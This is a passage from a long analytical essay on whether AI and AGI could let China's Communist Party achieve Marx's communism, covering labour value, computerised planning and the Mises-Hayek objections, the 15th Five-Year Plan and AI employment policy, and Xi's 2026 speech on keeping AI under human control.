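| 1 hour | 1 hour | 1,000 | 1,000 hours | 1,000 |
| 0.1 hours | 0.1 hours | 10,000 | 1,000 hours | 100 |

The coat in the last row is as warm as the one in the first, but its value is 99 percent lower. If people need only 1,000 coats, the labour embodied in all of them falls from 10,000 hours to 100. In Marx's theory, machines only pass on the value of the labour that built them, so profit has to come from the labour that workers add. The first company to automate does well because it can sell coats that take six minutes to make at the price of coats that take ten hours. Once its rivals catch up, there is very little new value to divide between wages and profits. This is why the economists in Varoufakis's report expect full automation to destroy capitalism.

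Cheng Meng (2026), of Wuhan University, rejects the proposal by some Chinese writers that knowledge now creates value in place of labour. Cheng argues that knowledge work, seen as a particular skilled activity, produces only use-value, and that value comes solely from abstract labour, meaning human effort regardless of the particular skill involved. On this view, an AI that designs a better coat gives society something more useful but adds no value.

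But the fall in value does not by itself provide anyone with goods. If every good takes a hundredth of the labour it used to, a coat still exchanges for the same number of chairs. The gain goes to people who can sell their labour, since an hour's wage can now buy a hundred times as much. Someone whom the machines have replaced has no wage and cannot afford even a coat worth six minutes of labour. In an economy where people live on wages, cheap goods can mean a slump. In *Why China can't win the AI-led industrial revolution* (2026), the economists Di Guo and Chenggang Xu describe China as already caught in a cycle of weak demand, overcapacity and falling prices.

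Most economists outside the Marxist tradition reject the labour theory of value and explain prices by scarcity and demand. Their view matters more as labour disappears. A coat that robots make with no human labour would have no value in Marx's sense, but it would still use fibre, electricity and land that could have gone to something else. Even a fully automated society would therefore need some way to decide what to make. Marx wrote in the *Critique* that nature is as much a source of use-values as labour.

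### What a computer adds to a plan

Feng's hope for a planned economy that works is now fairly common. According to the Russian broadcaster Vesti (2026), which relied on a summary by the business outlet RBC, The Economist reported in August 2026 that Chinese economists, some of them connected with state planning, think AI can fix the old weakness of socialist economies. Soviet planners worked with calculators and primitive computers. As a result, Vesti says, the planners of 1981 to 1985 ordered tinned seaweed in bulk because it was cheap, and it piled up in the shops because hardly anybody wanted it.

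A very small economy shows which part of the problem a computer can solve. Suppose there are only two industries, steel and electricity, and each uses some of both products:

- one unit of steel takes 0.2 units of steel and 0.4 of electricity;
- one unit of electricity takes 0.3 units of steel and 0.1 of electricity.

The planners want 60 units of steel and 30 of electricity left over for the public. They can't simply order those amounts, because the industries would use up part of them. If *s* is total steel output and *e* is total electricity output, the plan has to satisfy two equations:

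*s* = 0.2*s* + 0.3*e* + 60

*e* = 0.4*s* + 0.1*e* + 30

The solution is *s* = 105 and *e* = 80. The two industries use 45 units of steel (21 in steelmaking and 24 in power generation) and 50 units of electricity, which leaves exactly 60 units of steel and 30 of electricity. A real economy has millions of products and so millions of equations. Clerks could not solve that many by hand, but computers can solve very large systems of this kind.

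The same figures give the labour content of each good. If a unit of steel takes 2 hours of direct work and a unit of electricity takes 1, the whole plan needs 290 hours. When the labour used to make their inputs is included, a unit of steel takes about 3.67 hours and a unit of electricity about 2.33. If AI cut all direct labour to a hundredth, but not the materials needed per unit, the plan would need only 2.9 hours of work but still 105 units of steel and 80 of electricity.

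People, not the computer, supplied the targets of 60 and 30 and the figures for how much steel a power station needs. If the public would rather have 30 units of steel and 60 of electricity, the right totals are 75 and 100, and the computer finds them just as quickly. Most of the argument about socialist planning has been over whether planners could ever get the targets and the figures for what production requires right.

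### The objections of Mises and Hayek

The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises argued in 1920 that planners who own everything cannot work out what anything costs. If the state owns every steelworks and power station, nobody buys or sells them, so they have no market prices. The difficulty doesn't show in the example above because each industry has only one recipe. Suppose engineers find a second way to generate electricity that takes less steel but more labour. To choose between the two, the planners must know how much steel an hour of labour is worth.

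In 1939 the Soviet mathematician and economist Leonid Kantorovich found a partial answer, a method now called linear programming. It finds the best use of limited resources and calculates what one more unit of each would be worth. But the method needs a goal to maximise, so someone has to decide how much a warm flat matters compared with a new bridge or a free afternoon. In a planned economy, whoever sets the goal decides this, whereas in a market people decide part of it by how they spend their own money, and those with more money have more influence.

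Friedrich Hayek, who had been close to Mises in Vienna, emphasized knowledge. Much of the knowledge an economy depends on is local, temporary and unwritten, such as a foreman's sense that one furnace works badly in damp weather. Prices let people act on such knowledge without reporting it to anyone. Diplomatic Courier's *Would AI Enabled Communism Work* explains that Hayek's followers used this argument for decades against all kinds of regulation, on the grounds that interfering with prices makes it harder for a society to adapt to change. AI has reopened the question of central planning. Robson and Tosi, in *AI and Political Economy*, quote the economist Daron Acemoglu asking whether, if planners had vastly more computing power, Hayek would "then be happy with central planning". The Financial Times columnist Martin Sandbu has asked much the same question, according to APG's *AI and the upside-down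 world* (2026).

On preferences, supporters of planning reply that a planned economy can still have shops. People could spend Marx's labour certificates as they liked, and planners would lower the price of goods that piled up unsold and order less of them. The Polish economist Oskar Lange proposed a similar scheme in the 1930s, and AI could run it from hour to hour. Samothrakis (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and modern planned economies*, describes a revival of interest in computerised planning and points out that it draws on the same methods as AI, including optimisation, game theory and machine learning. Purchase records can show a good deal about which existing goods people want, but less about demand for goods that nobody has invented yet.

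The IMF's *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise* (2025) develops this last point, warning that a central system would mistake the consensus in its data for the truth and refuse resources to the few people who were right. A language model trained in 1633 would have supported the view that the sun goes round the earth, and one trained on nineteenth-century texts would have ruled out human flight. This objection is stronger against a single planner than against AI itself. AI systems have since made discoveries in mathematics, and a planner could set aside resources for many independent teams to try unpopular ideas. The planner would have to accept that these teams would usually be wrong and would sometimes prove officials wrong.

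Managers also have an incentive to misreport what they need. Suppose the manager of the power stations claims to need 0.36 units of steel per unit of electricity when the true figure is 0.3. The computer uses the false figure and raises the planned totals to 112.5 units of steel and about 83.3 of electricity. The power stations receive 30 units of steel, use 25 and keep 5 in reserve, so their manager never misses a target. The plan is internally consistent, but it wastes steel and electricity. More computing power would not help unless someone could check the report.

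AGI would weaken some of these objections more than others. If AI systems ran the furnaces, the foreman's knowledge would be stored in machines that the state could copy and query, and sensors could expose a false report about steel. An AI manager need not have a human manager's incentive to seek a quiet life or a promotion, although its owners would have to make sure that it reported honestly. Knowledge of how to produce things would be much easier to centralise than it was in Hayek's day. It would still be harder to find out what people want, particularly if they had reason to hide it from the government. So a Party that controlled AGI could probably run a planned economy far better than the Soviet Union did. The Party would also choose the plan's goals, which the equations do not determine.

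### Chinese sceptics

Some of the sharpest criticism of AI communism comes from Chinese Marxists. Gong Yongdan (2025), of Beihang University in Beijing, reviewed Western writers on the left who expect communism to grow out of digital technology, including those who promise a "fully automated luxury" version. Gong accuses them of technological utopianism and of giving up on the working class. He warns against believing either that communism will arrive with a technological "singularity" or that it is an illusion, and his remedy for both is trust in China's path and the Party's leadership. An earlier article, *Will Big Data Lead to an End of Capitalism?*, similarly argues that new technology in capitalist countries repairs some of the system's weaknesses for a time, but deepens its conflicts and leaves private ownership in place.

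The Academy's writers are also cautious. In *Historical Materialist Reflections on the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Lan Yang agrees that AI will greatly reduce the labour society needs, but rejects belief in "technological omnipotence" and insists that freedom does not follow automatically, because it depends on the social system. Lan is confident that China's system will direct AI to the people's benefit, and recommends job training, better unemployment insurance and "high-quality and full employment". Full employment is a sensible aim for the 2020s, but it is very different from a society without wage labour.

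Yang Tianyu, in *The Distribution Paradox of Capitalist Intelligentization and Its Alternatives* (2026), argues that AI widens inequality only under certain forms of ownership. One of Yang's examples of capitalist exploitation is a factory where sensors in a wristwatch record each worker's movements and a computer adjusts the workload to match. State ownership of the factory would make little difference to the person wearing the watch unless the workers, rather than state managers, could decide what it measured or take it off. These writers see the danger mainly in private capital, so they say less about what officials might do with the same tools.

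### Who would make the Party give up power?

Marx and Lenin explained why a state might become unnecessary, but not what would happen if the people in charge of it wanted to stay. Lenin counted on ordinary people to replace the state. Armed workers would take over from the army and police, and everyone would learn to keep the accounts and take a turn at administration, until government was no longer a special job. AGI makes this less likely. If machines kept the accounts and did the policing, citizens would not need to learn administration and workers would not be the ones with the weapons. AGI could therefore bring the abundance that is supposed to make the state unnecessary while also allowing a small group to run the state alone.

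Marx's own economics gives another reason for doubt. In the *Critique*, he argued against socialists who wanted fairer shares without changing ownership, writing that the distribution of consumer goods is "only a consequence" of who holds the means of production. If AI does nearly all the producing and the Party controls the AI, the same principle implies that the Party will determine what everyone receives. Legal common ownership would not change this unless the public could also remove the people who manage the property. Marx would answer that officials are not a class, because they do not own what they manage. But that distinction may not matter to people who depend on those officials for everything.

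Even if the state withered away, the Party might remain. Lenin's argument is about police, courts and armies, and a party could still choose society's goals without most of these. The Party might step back, because in a rich society losing office would no longer mean losing one's income, and some leaders may sincerely want what Marx wanted. But former rulers might fear punishment for what they had done in power, and leaders who believed the Party was indispensable would think it irresponsible to leave.

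"Confucian communism", a name for attempts to combine Marx's goal with China's older ethics, would remove the difficulty by no longer requiring rulers to give up power. The philosopher Gan Yang made a related argument in 2007, that the name "People's Republic of China" already describes a Confucian socialist republic. Confucian ethics values unequal relationships, between parents and children and between rulers and subjects, in which each side has duties to the other. A society based on it could distribute goods by need and still have rulers, who would be expected to be wise and benevolent. This would suit the Party far better than Lenin's version. But its subjects would depend on the rulers' virtue, and after AGI they would have little recourse if the rulers governed badly.

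Varoufakis raises the same problem at the end of his report, after a sympathetic account of the economists' hopes. He asks whether, even if they are right about abundance, the Chinese state will use the goods and free time to help people flourish, and whether it will "wither away eagerly", but he does not answer. He fears that "a parasitic elite" could instead use AI to enrich itself, as he believes the big American technology companies do.

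## What economic plans reveal: new quality productive forces, AI Plus and the 2035 targets

The economists who expect AI to bring communism are counting on the Chinese state to distribute what the machines make, and its economic plans give a rough idea of whether it is preparing to do so. The latest, the 15th Five-Year Plan, covers 2026 to 2030 and went before the legislature in March 2026. In the English text, EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, the government puts public and private spending on research and development at 2.8 percent of a GDP of about 140 trillion yuan, or almost 4 trillion yuan a year. It wants this spending to grow by more than 7 percent annually, which would make it about 40 percent larger by 2030. Semiconductor companies may also get up to 500 billion yuan in extra subsidies, according to a Bloomberg report that Arcesati cites in *China's next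 five-year bet on AI*. In the chapter on social security, the planners promise to raise the basic pension "gradually" but give no amount.

### New quality productive forces

The slogan behind this spending is "new quality productive forces", Xi's term for growth driven by advanced technology. Cheng and Chen's *Vigorously Develop New Quality Productive Forces and Accelerate Chinese-style Modernization* dates the term to 7 September 2023, when Xi used it at a meeting on reviving China's north-east. He repeated it the next day to the leaders of Heilongjiang, one of the country's oldest centres of heavy industry. By March 2024 it was part of the top policy priority in the premier's annual report, according to Brookings's *Unleashing new quality productive forces*.

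Xi gave the Politburo the official definition of new quality productive forces on 31 January 2024, and the Party journal Qiushi printed it in *Understanding New Quality Productive Forces and Accelerating Their Development* (2024). Under this definition, the forces must fit the Party's "new development philosophy" of innovative, coordinated, green, open and shared growth. They arise from breakthroughs in technology, new ways of allocating labour, capital and other inputs, and the upgrading of industry. They also transform workers, their tools and the materials they work on, which now include data. According to Qiushi's commentary, the workers best suited to the new forces are top experts and people who can operate advanced equipment, "not ordinary workers who engage in simple repetitive labor".

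The last part of the definition is a measure of success, a large increase in total factor productivity. This is the part of output that added labour and capital do not explain. Economists usually calculate its growth as a remainder:

*growth of productivity = growth of output − a × growth of capital − (1 − a) × growth of labour*

Here *a* is capital's share of national income. Suppose *a* is one half, and in one year output grows by 5 percent, capital grows by 6 percent and the workforce shrinks by 1 percent. Capital then contributes 3 points of growth and labour subtracts half a point. The remaining 2.5 points are growth in total factor productivity, which may reflect better technology, better management or errors in the data.

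A country with an ageing population and poor returns on new investment has good reason to want this number to rise. But it measures how efficiently an economy produces, not what it produces, so a missile factory and a hospital can both add to it. It would also be an odd guide after AGI, because economists count robots as capital. A country that doubled its output by installing millions more robots might record no gain in productivity.

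The policy is less new than the slogan. *What's New About China's New Quality Productive Forces* (Breslin and Ren, 2024) describes it as an update of earlier drives to make advanced goods at home, with more concern about security. American controls on chip exports since 2022 have given Beijing a strong reason to want its own technology, whatever its long-term aims. The slogan's Marxist language struck Breslin and Ren, because Marx associated new productive forces with the replacement of one economic system by another.

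### AI Plus and the smart society

In August 2025 the government applied this language directly to AI. *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), usually called the AI Plus Opinions, is an instruction from the State Council, China's cabinet, to every ministry and province. Its stated purpose is to "reshape humanity's paradigms of production and living" and bring about "profound transformations in the relations of production".

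The State Council aims for the "penetration rate" of smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. By 2035, it aims for China to have fully entered the stage of an "intelligent economy and smart society", in support of the Party's goal of basic socialist modernization by the same year.

It is unclear what the percentages measure. The State Council counts AI-enabled phones and cars as smart devices, so a country could move much closer to 70 percent by replacing its old phones. Estimates of business use also vary with the definition. *Workers in China worry over being replaced* (Chan and Fu, 2026) cites an estimate from the research firm IDC that 47.5 percent of industrial companies used AI models and agents in 2025, up from 9.6 percent a year earlier. The official figure for manufacturers above a certain size is "more than 30 percent". Arcesati regards the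 targets as signals to officials and companies about where to direct their efforts. The targets are clear enough for that purpose, since they show that the government wants AI in use everywhere soon.

The State Council wants AI to speed up scientific discovery, tutor children, help doctors in basic clinics and keep old people company. It also wants AI to give early warning of threats to public security and to identify information online more precisely. The list therefore combines uses a government would want if it cared about its people with uses it would want if it meant to control them. The Party gives no hint of which it would choose if they conflicted.

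The State Council asks philosophers and social scientists to study how AI affects people's judgment and ethical norms, and to develop a theory of "AI for good". This official invitation to think about values bears directly on whether they could be re-examined, though it comes in a document that opens by taking Xi Jinping Thought as its guide.

### Is the Party planning for AGI?

In the Five-Year Plan, the government promises to encourage several kinds of AI "while actively exploring pathways towards general AI". *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (AI Safety in China, 2026) reviews all 30 of the plan's references to AI and treats this one as the most novel. The planners name general AI as an aim only here, although they also list a "brain-inspired general intelligence system" among projects in brain science.

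The Chinese term, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can mean artificial general intelligence in the English sense or AI with many uses. Johnson (2025), in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, takes it in the stronger sense. His best evidence comes from Beijing's city government rather than the national one. In 2020 the city backed an institute whose task is to build agents with the core cognitive abilities of a human being, and in 2023 it published measures for "exploring new paths toward AGI". But Johnson also quotes a June 2025 ministry statement that uses *tongyong* for general-purpose models, as opposed to models for one industry. The planners make the same contrast in the sentence after the disputed phrase, which favours the weaker reading.

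The rest of the plan suggests that its drafters did not expect machines to replace most workers, whatever they meant by the phrase. They intend to raise the retirement age. They want GDP per head in 2035 to be double its 2020 level, which requires growth of a little under 5 percent a year, whereas an economy growing at 20 percent a year would double in less than four years. AI Safety in China concludes that Beijing is still concentrating on nearer-term uses. The plan can therefore show how the Party ranks its aims in an ordinary economy, but the Party has not yet published a plan for an economy in which machines have replaced most workers.

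### Twenty indicators, eight of them binding

The most precise statement of those aims is a table of 20 indicators at the front of the plan. The planners mark each one as "binding" or "anticipatory". Broadly, officials must meet the binding targets, while the government relies more on companies and households to meet the anticipatory ones.

| Field | Binding | Anticipatory |
|---|---|---|
| Growth and technology | None | GDP; labour productivity; urbanisation; research spending; patents; digital industries' share of GDP |
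| People's wellbeing | Years of schooling | Unemployment; income per head; doctors and nurses; nursing beds for the elderly; nursery places; life expectancy |
| Environment | Carbon emissions per unit of GDP; non-fossil energy; air quality; water quality; forest cover | None |
| Security | Grain capacity; energy capacity | None |

The plan probably calls a target "binding" when the state can meet it by its own decisions, such as closing a polluting plant or building a grain store. It can't order companies to invent things. Growth also needs no special label, because officials already have many reasons to pursue it. If "binding" meant "most important", the leadership would care more about forests than about growth or technology, which is hard to believe of a government that calls economic development its "central task".

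This explanation doesn't cover everything, though. The state could provide nursing beds and nursery places about as reliably as it plants trees, but it chose to make both targets expectations rather than binding commitments. The two security targets are binding and require enough capacity to produce 725 million tonnes of grain a year and energy equal to 5.8 billion tonnes of coal. So where the government controls the result, it has bound itself more firmly on food, energy and the environment than on care for the old and the very young. Local governments are short of money, so the difference may reflect caution about costs more than a judgment about what matters.

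None of the 20 indicators measures inequality, although Xi asked in 2021 for "rational and workable systems of targets" for common prosperity, which is supposed to narrow the gaps in income and consumption. The table has a target for average income, which should grow in step with GDP, and elsewhere in the plan the government says pay should rise in line with labour productivity. Both sound like protection against a future in which the owners of machines take everything.

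A small example shows how little they would protect. In an economy of 100 workers, each makes one unit of goods and earns half a unit. AI then allows 10 of them to make 200 units, and the other 90 lose their jobs. Output per worker has risen twentyfold, so if pay keeps up with productivity, each of the 10 now earns 10 units. Total wages have risen from 50 to 100, so average income has doubled along with output, but 90 people earn nothing. Of the plan's targets for growth, pay and jobs, only the one to keep urban unemployment below 5.5 percent would reveal the problem, and the unemployment rate doesn't count people who have given up looking for work.

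### Common prosperity without "welfarism"

What those 90 people could expect depends on what the Party means by common prosperity. Xi explained the term to the Party's commission on the economy in August 2021. In the published excerpt, *Making Solid Progress Toward Common Prosperity* (Xi, 2022), he said it means prosperity for everyone but not "rigid egalitarianism". He called for notable progress by 2035 and said that by mid-century the gaps in income and consumption should be within "an appropriate range", which he did not specify. He wanted more people in the middle of the income scale, better public services for the poor, and limits on "excessively high" incomes through taxes and charitable giving.

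Xi gave several reasons for wanting this. It would make people happy, which would "in turn" strengthen the foundations of the Party's long-term rule. It would also produce the skilled workers that a modern economy needs and prevent the social division and populism he saw in other countries. Only people's happiness would clearly still be a reason after AGI. Xi's "in turn" suggests that he regards happiness as the aim and political support as a consequence, but the speech doesn't show how much the leadership would give up for people's happiness if nothing else depended on it.

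In the same speech, he said the government "cannot take on everything" and should concentrate on basic needs. Even when China is richer, he warned, it must not overdo social security and must "steer clear of the idleness-breeding trap of welfarism". This suggests that he dislikes handouts more for their effect on character than for their cost, since he expected the objection to hold when the state had more money. He also said that a happy life comes from hard work, and criticised young people who "lie flat", a Chinese expression for opting out of the struggle to get ahead.

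Still, the richer China that Xi had in mind in 2021 was presumably one where people worked. In such a country, someone else has to produce what an idle person consumes. Xi may never have had to consider whether he would still object to idleness if machines produced everything and nobody had to work to support idle people.

### What the government does about lost jobs

The question is becoming less theoretical. Chan and Fu describe a Beijing programmer whose boss asked him whether AI could soon do his job. Two weeks later, he was laid off with about 160 colleagues. Urban unemployment is around 5 percent, but it is roughly three times as high among non-students aged 16 to 24.

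The government's answer so far has been to keep people in work. In June 2026 it published a five-year employment plan that requires officials to develop ways to track how AI creates and destroys jobs. The Next Web, in *China's new five-year plan makes tracking AI's hit to jobs a national priority*, notes that officials are mostly told to research and explore, and that this plan, unlike the previous one, sets no target for new urban jobs. A wage blueprint followed in July. Li (2026) reports in *China targets wage reform to shield labour market from AI disruptions* that its measures against inequality include collective bargaining and vocational training.

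The strongest step came on 23 October 2026, with new guidelines on employment and AI. They list 18 tasks, including retraining, better social security for gig workers and changes to income distribution to suit AI, according to Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to promote employment amid AI advances* (2026). The State Council also told local governments to "exercise prudence over the scope, intensity and pace" of AI in labour-intensive industries. Farquharson (2026), in *China's AI Jobs Problem*, says no authoritative body had previously called so plainly for slower adoption. The government still wants AI to spread, starting with dangerous jobs and industries that cannot find workers, according to Yicai Global's *China Issues Guidelines to Mitigate AI's Impact on Jobs* (2026).

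The guidelines are good evidence that the leadership will accept some loss of efficiency to protect workers. They are weaker evidence that it cares about the workers themselves, since employment has long been politically sensitive in Beijing because of its link to social stability (Huang, *China unveils 'employment-first' plan that includes developing new AI-related jobs*).

Many of the Chinese economists in Farquharson's survey doubt that the state has the money for either retraining or wider social security. One warns that reforming social security could take ten to twenty years, by which time falling wages and weak demand may have reinforced each other for too long. Some have discussed a "robot tax" on monopoly profits from AI, but cautiously, because it would discourage companies from modernising. Official media recommend new work such as labelling data for AI models, which people on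 social media describe as repetitive and badly paid.

### If most people's work were not needed

The Five-Year Plan keeps "distribution according to work" as the main way people receive income, but also has the market reward the owners of other inputs, such as capital and data, for what they contribute. In an economy that needed little human work, these rules would send nearly all income to the owners of the machines. The plan mostly tries to help people left out by getting them jobs. Officials must ensure that every household has at least one working member, and they can use publicly funded jobs for people nobody else will hire. Extended far enough, this policy would fill the country with jobs that exist only to justify paying someone. That may be better than destitution, and some people would prefer it to an allowance, but it would take up the free time that Marx expected communism to provide.

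The planners intend to keep transferring state-owned capital into the social security funds. If AI made that capital enormously valuable, the transfers could support everyone, and the Party could describe the payments as the people's return on their own property rather than as welfare.

Some Chinese writers already propose this. In July 2026 the business newspaper Yicai published an article by a project group at the Pangoal think tank. It describes a society where most people work very little or not at all. Everyone would have free basic services and a regular cash dividend, paid from a public fund that owned shares in AI companies, computing centres and their suppliers. The group also wants society to recognise art, study and caring for family as contributions.

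People closer to the Party have made more limited proposals. In June 2026 Cai Fang, one of the country's leading labour economists, wrote a front-page article for the newspaper of the Central Party School, which trains senior officials. He expects AI to advance toward AGI and to displace the most expert workers as well as the average ones, perhaps irreversibly, according to *Cai Fang's prescription for AI job disruption in China* (Guo and Jia, 2026). He suggests drawing on the idea of a universal basic income to strengthen poor relief, and giving every old person an unconditional basic pension. In October the School's journal printed a paper arguing that social security fails to narrow inequality and calling for higher pensions for farmers and lower ones for civil servants. Its lead author sits on the legislature's Standing Committee and advised on the Five-Year Plan, according to *China's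 Social Security System Fails to Narrow Inequality, Chinese Scholars Argue* (Jia and Zhu, 2026).

None of this is policy, and Xi has not withdrawn his warning. But well-placed people have argued for handouts in the Party's own publications despite his distaste for them. The leadership could still change its position, at least on distribution.

### Would the new productive forces undermine the Party?

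The Party takes the term "productive forces" from Marx, who wrote in 1847 that when people acquire new productive forces "they change all their social relations", and who expected the old political order to fall as a result. Breslin and Ren find it a little surprising that a ruling party would choose this vocabulary for its own economic programme. *Xi Jinping and the Unsettling Logic of Marxist History*, published in India's World, argues that if China masters AI and the other new technologies, Marx's theory predicts pressure for a different kind of politics, in which the Party could become marginal.

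The magazine attributes three replies to Party theorists, and versions of each appear in Chinese writing. One is that the Party guides the forces of history instead of being subject to them. China Policy's *what are new productive forces?* cites Liu Dian, of Fudan University in Shanghai, as saying that the new slogan expresses the Party's view that it guides the development of productive forces. This would explain how the Party might avoid Marx's prediction, but only if its leaders can recognise when their own power is the obstacle and are willing to remove it. Marx thought ruling classes could not do this because they lived off the old arrangements. The Party's answer, that it has no interests of its own, assumes the point in dispute.

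Another reply is that the Chinese system has already adapted, and handles new technology better than capitalist democracies do. Qiushi says socialism's strength is that it can develop productive forces faster than capitalism. Critics counter that innovation needs open debate and tolerance of failure, and India's World cites the government's crackdown on its own technology companies, which wiped out hundreds of billions in market value. Those critics would have expected China to fall far behind in AI, but its best open models are only about three months behind the leading American system. So far, Party rule has not held the new productive forces back very much.

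The remaining reply is to define "relations of production" narrowly, as the way companies and research institutes are run. Qiushi says the new forces will "inevitably lead to revolutionary changes" in these relations, but the changes it then describes are new management methods, reforms of economic and scientific institutions, and better ways to train and pay talented people. In the Five-Year Plan, the government promises to adapt "the superstructure to the economic base", which could in principle include the Party's own position. But the promise appears in a paragraph about removing barriers to development, in a list of principles that begins with the Party's leadership in all areas and at all stages. The changes the planners specify, such as a registration system for property rights in data and rules about who owns what an AI produces, do alter the relations of production, but none of them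 affects who governs.

Marx's prediction also depended on a group of people with the power to force change. Merchants and manufacturers who had grown rich from new ways of producing overthrew feudalism, and Marx expected factory workers to overthrow capitalism in turn, because industry brought them together and could not run without them. AI may not create a group like that. The more completely it replaces workers, the less they can achieve by going on strike. The owners of AI companies would be in a stronger position, but the Party has already shown that it can discipline them, and in his 2021 speech Xi committed it to opposing the "disorderly expansion of capital". The Party might therefore survive the new productive forces because nobody outside it would have the power to make it change, which is not a reason its theorists give.

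## What the Party wants for the rest of the world: speeches and scholars' readings

The economic plans are mostly about China, but a Party that controlled AGI would also have to decide how to treat the nearly seven billion people who live elsewhere. When Xi opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, he asked how humans should "get along with thinking machines" and proposed four principles for all countries (*Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, 2026, official English text).

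The first principle is openness, including open-source AI. The second is that governments should use laws, monitoring, early warnings and emergency plans to keep AI "always under human control". Here Xi also objected to countries that put their own security above that of others. According to *Xi Jinping warns against creating 'new historical injustices' in AI era* (Ma, 2026), he was criticizing the treatment of AI as a national security matter. The third principle is that AI should not erode the diversity of civilizations or the distinctness of each country's culture, and that "humanity's common values" must shape AI's values. The fourth is cooperation, with an important role for the United Nations and help for poorer countries, so that AI does not create a "new historical injustice".

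Xi's specific promises were modest. Over five years, China will offer developing countries 5,000 places in AI courses, or about 1,000 a year. It will also set up AI centres with six regional groupings and give 30 countries access to a weather-warning system. These are ordinary foreign aid, and one can infer little from them about how the Party would share the output of an economy run by AGI.

### What "control" and "common values" mean

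Near the end of the speech, Xi called for measures to "forestall loss of control". In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a collection of specialists' comments, Rebecca Arcesati says this is his first known mention of that risk for AI specifically. She cautions that "control" in Chinese AI policy can also mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. Another contributor, Xiaomeng Lu, thinks Chinese leaders are paying more attention to safety because China's models are catching up and a country that wants to lead in AI has to address other countries' fears.

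If Xi means what he said, the Party would not give machines control of the world. But human control could mean control by an elected parliament, by the seven members of the Politburo's Standing Committee, or by Xi alone.

The Party distinguishes "common values" from "universal values", which it rejects. In Document No. 9, an internal directive of 2013, it told officials to resist universal values. The two sets overlap, since the Party's common values include democracy and freedom. The disagreement is about who may judge whether a country lives up to them. People who believe in universal values think that freedom of speech means roughly the same thing in Shanghai as in Toronto, so anyone may criticise a government for denying it. The Party holds that all nations share the values but that each realises them in its own way. In his Global Civilization Initiative of March 2023, Xi asked countries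 not to impose their own values or models on others.

An AI built on common values in this sense might praise freedom everywhere while accepting each government's account of what freedom allows. That would protect a small country from a foreign AI that taught its children foreign ideas, but it wouldn't help dissidents or minorities whose own government defined the national culture in a way that excluded them. Johanna Costigan, also writing for DigiChina, suggests Taiwan as a test of Xi's sincerity. Taiwan is developing a language model based on its own government data, minority languages and traditional Chinese characters. Costigan finds it hard to imagine Beijing supporting this, despite its calls for respect for other cultures.

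The Party calls the world it wants a "community with a shared future for mankind". In his 2017 congress report, Xi described it as an open, inclusive, clean and beautiful world with lasting peace, universal security and common prosperity. Few people would object to these aims. The rules that Chinese diplomats attach to them, such as non-interference and settling disputes by talking, apply between states and give individuals no rights they could assert against their own governments.

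### A new organisation and a promise to Trump

The day before the speech, 29 countries signed an agreement to set up the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China had proposed a year earlier. WAICO is an independent intergovernmental body headquartered in Shanghai, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The founders include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela, 10 African countries and 12 Asian countries (The Next Web, *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026). Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed two weeks later (Fudan University, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026).

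RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) lists wider access to AI and more cooperation under the principles of the UN Charter among WAICO's stated objectives. But WAICO operates outside the UN system, as Caixin Global's *China Launches Shanghai-Based AI Governance Body With 29 Founding Nations* (2026) reports, although the UN secretary-general attended the signing. A China Diplomacy commentary (2025) put non-interference, training and infrastructure at the core of WAICO's mission. Kendra Schaefer, another of the DigiChina contributors, sees WAICO as a bid to compete with Washington over the rules for AI and to draw developing countries toward Chinese technology. Schaefer adds that China's earlier organisations for governing technology have not been very successful.

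Xi also spoke of human control with the American president. After their talks in September 2026, the Chinese government reported that Xi had told Donald Trump the two countries could continue a dialogue on AI and jointly prevent its misuse (Stan (2026), *‘Always under human control’*). They met again in Shenzhen in November, and China's account of that meeting repeated that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" (Catherine Thorbecke (2026), *The AI arms race has a new front*). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne (2026), *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). No written statement released after the talks contained that agreement, according to Voice of America (2026), *US, China leaders agree on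 human control of military SI...*.

The phrase's consistent use from July to November suggests that it is settled policy. The promise was also easy to make while the United States held the lead. In the same week, Trump rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). A government that is behind in a technology gains from common limits on it, whether or not it would support them if it were ahead.

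### The case that China's aims are limited

Political scientists have examined how far such statements can be trusted. In *What Does China Want?*, Kang, Wong and Chan (2025) drew on 12,000 articles and hundreds of Xi's speeches. Their main sources were the Party newspaper People's Daily, the journal Qiushi and speeches by senior officials. They used software to trace the expressions "struggle", "rise of the East, decline of the West" and "no intention to replace the United States" through these texts. They concluded that China is a "status quo power" whose leaders worry mostly about stability at home, and that its aims abroad are clear, long-standing and limited to borders, sovereignty and trade.

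In the Foreign Affairs essay *What China Doesn’t Want* (2025), the same scholars, Kang, Wong and Chan, found that cooperation was the dominant theme of the 176 speeches in which Xi mentioned the United States between 2012 and 2024. They also read 290 speeches by Xi and two of his foreign ministers and found no stated wish to be a hegemon that sets global rules alone. The line about the East rising, which alarmed many people in Washington, had appeared in only 32 People's Daily articles. The scholars take it as a description of a trend, and they write that when Xi uses it, he often adds that China does not intend to change or replace the United States.

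Kang and colleagues also rely on China's actions. The Qing empire, which ruled until 1912, covered 13 million square kilometres at its height, and today's China covers 9.42 million. Beijing does not claim the lost lands that now belong to Mongolia, Russia and other neighbours. In the 1960s it gave up more than 500 square kilometres to settle its border with North Korea, and in 1999 and 2000 it signed border treaties with Vietnam. Beijing does claim Taiwan, and Chinese governments did so long before the island made computer chips, so Kang and colleagues infer that Beijing would want Taiwan even if it had no military or economic value.

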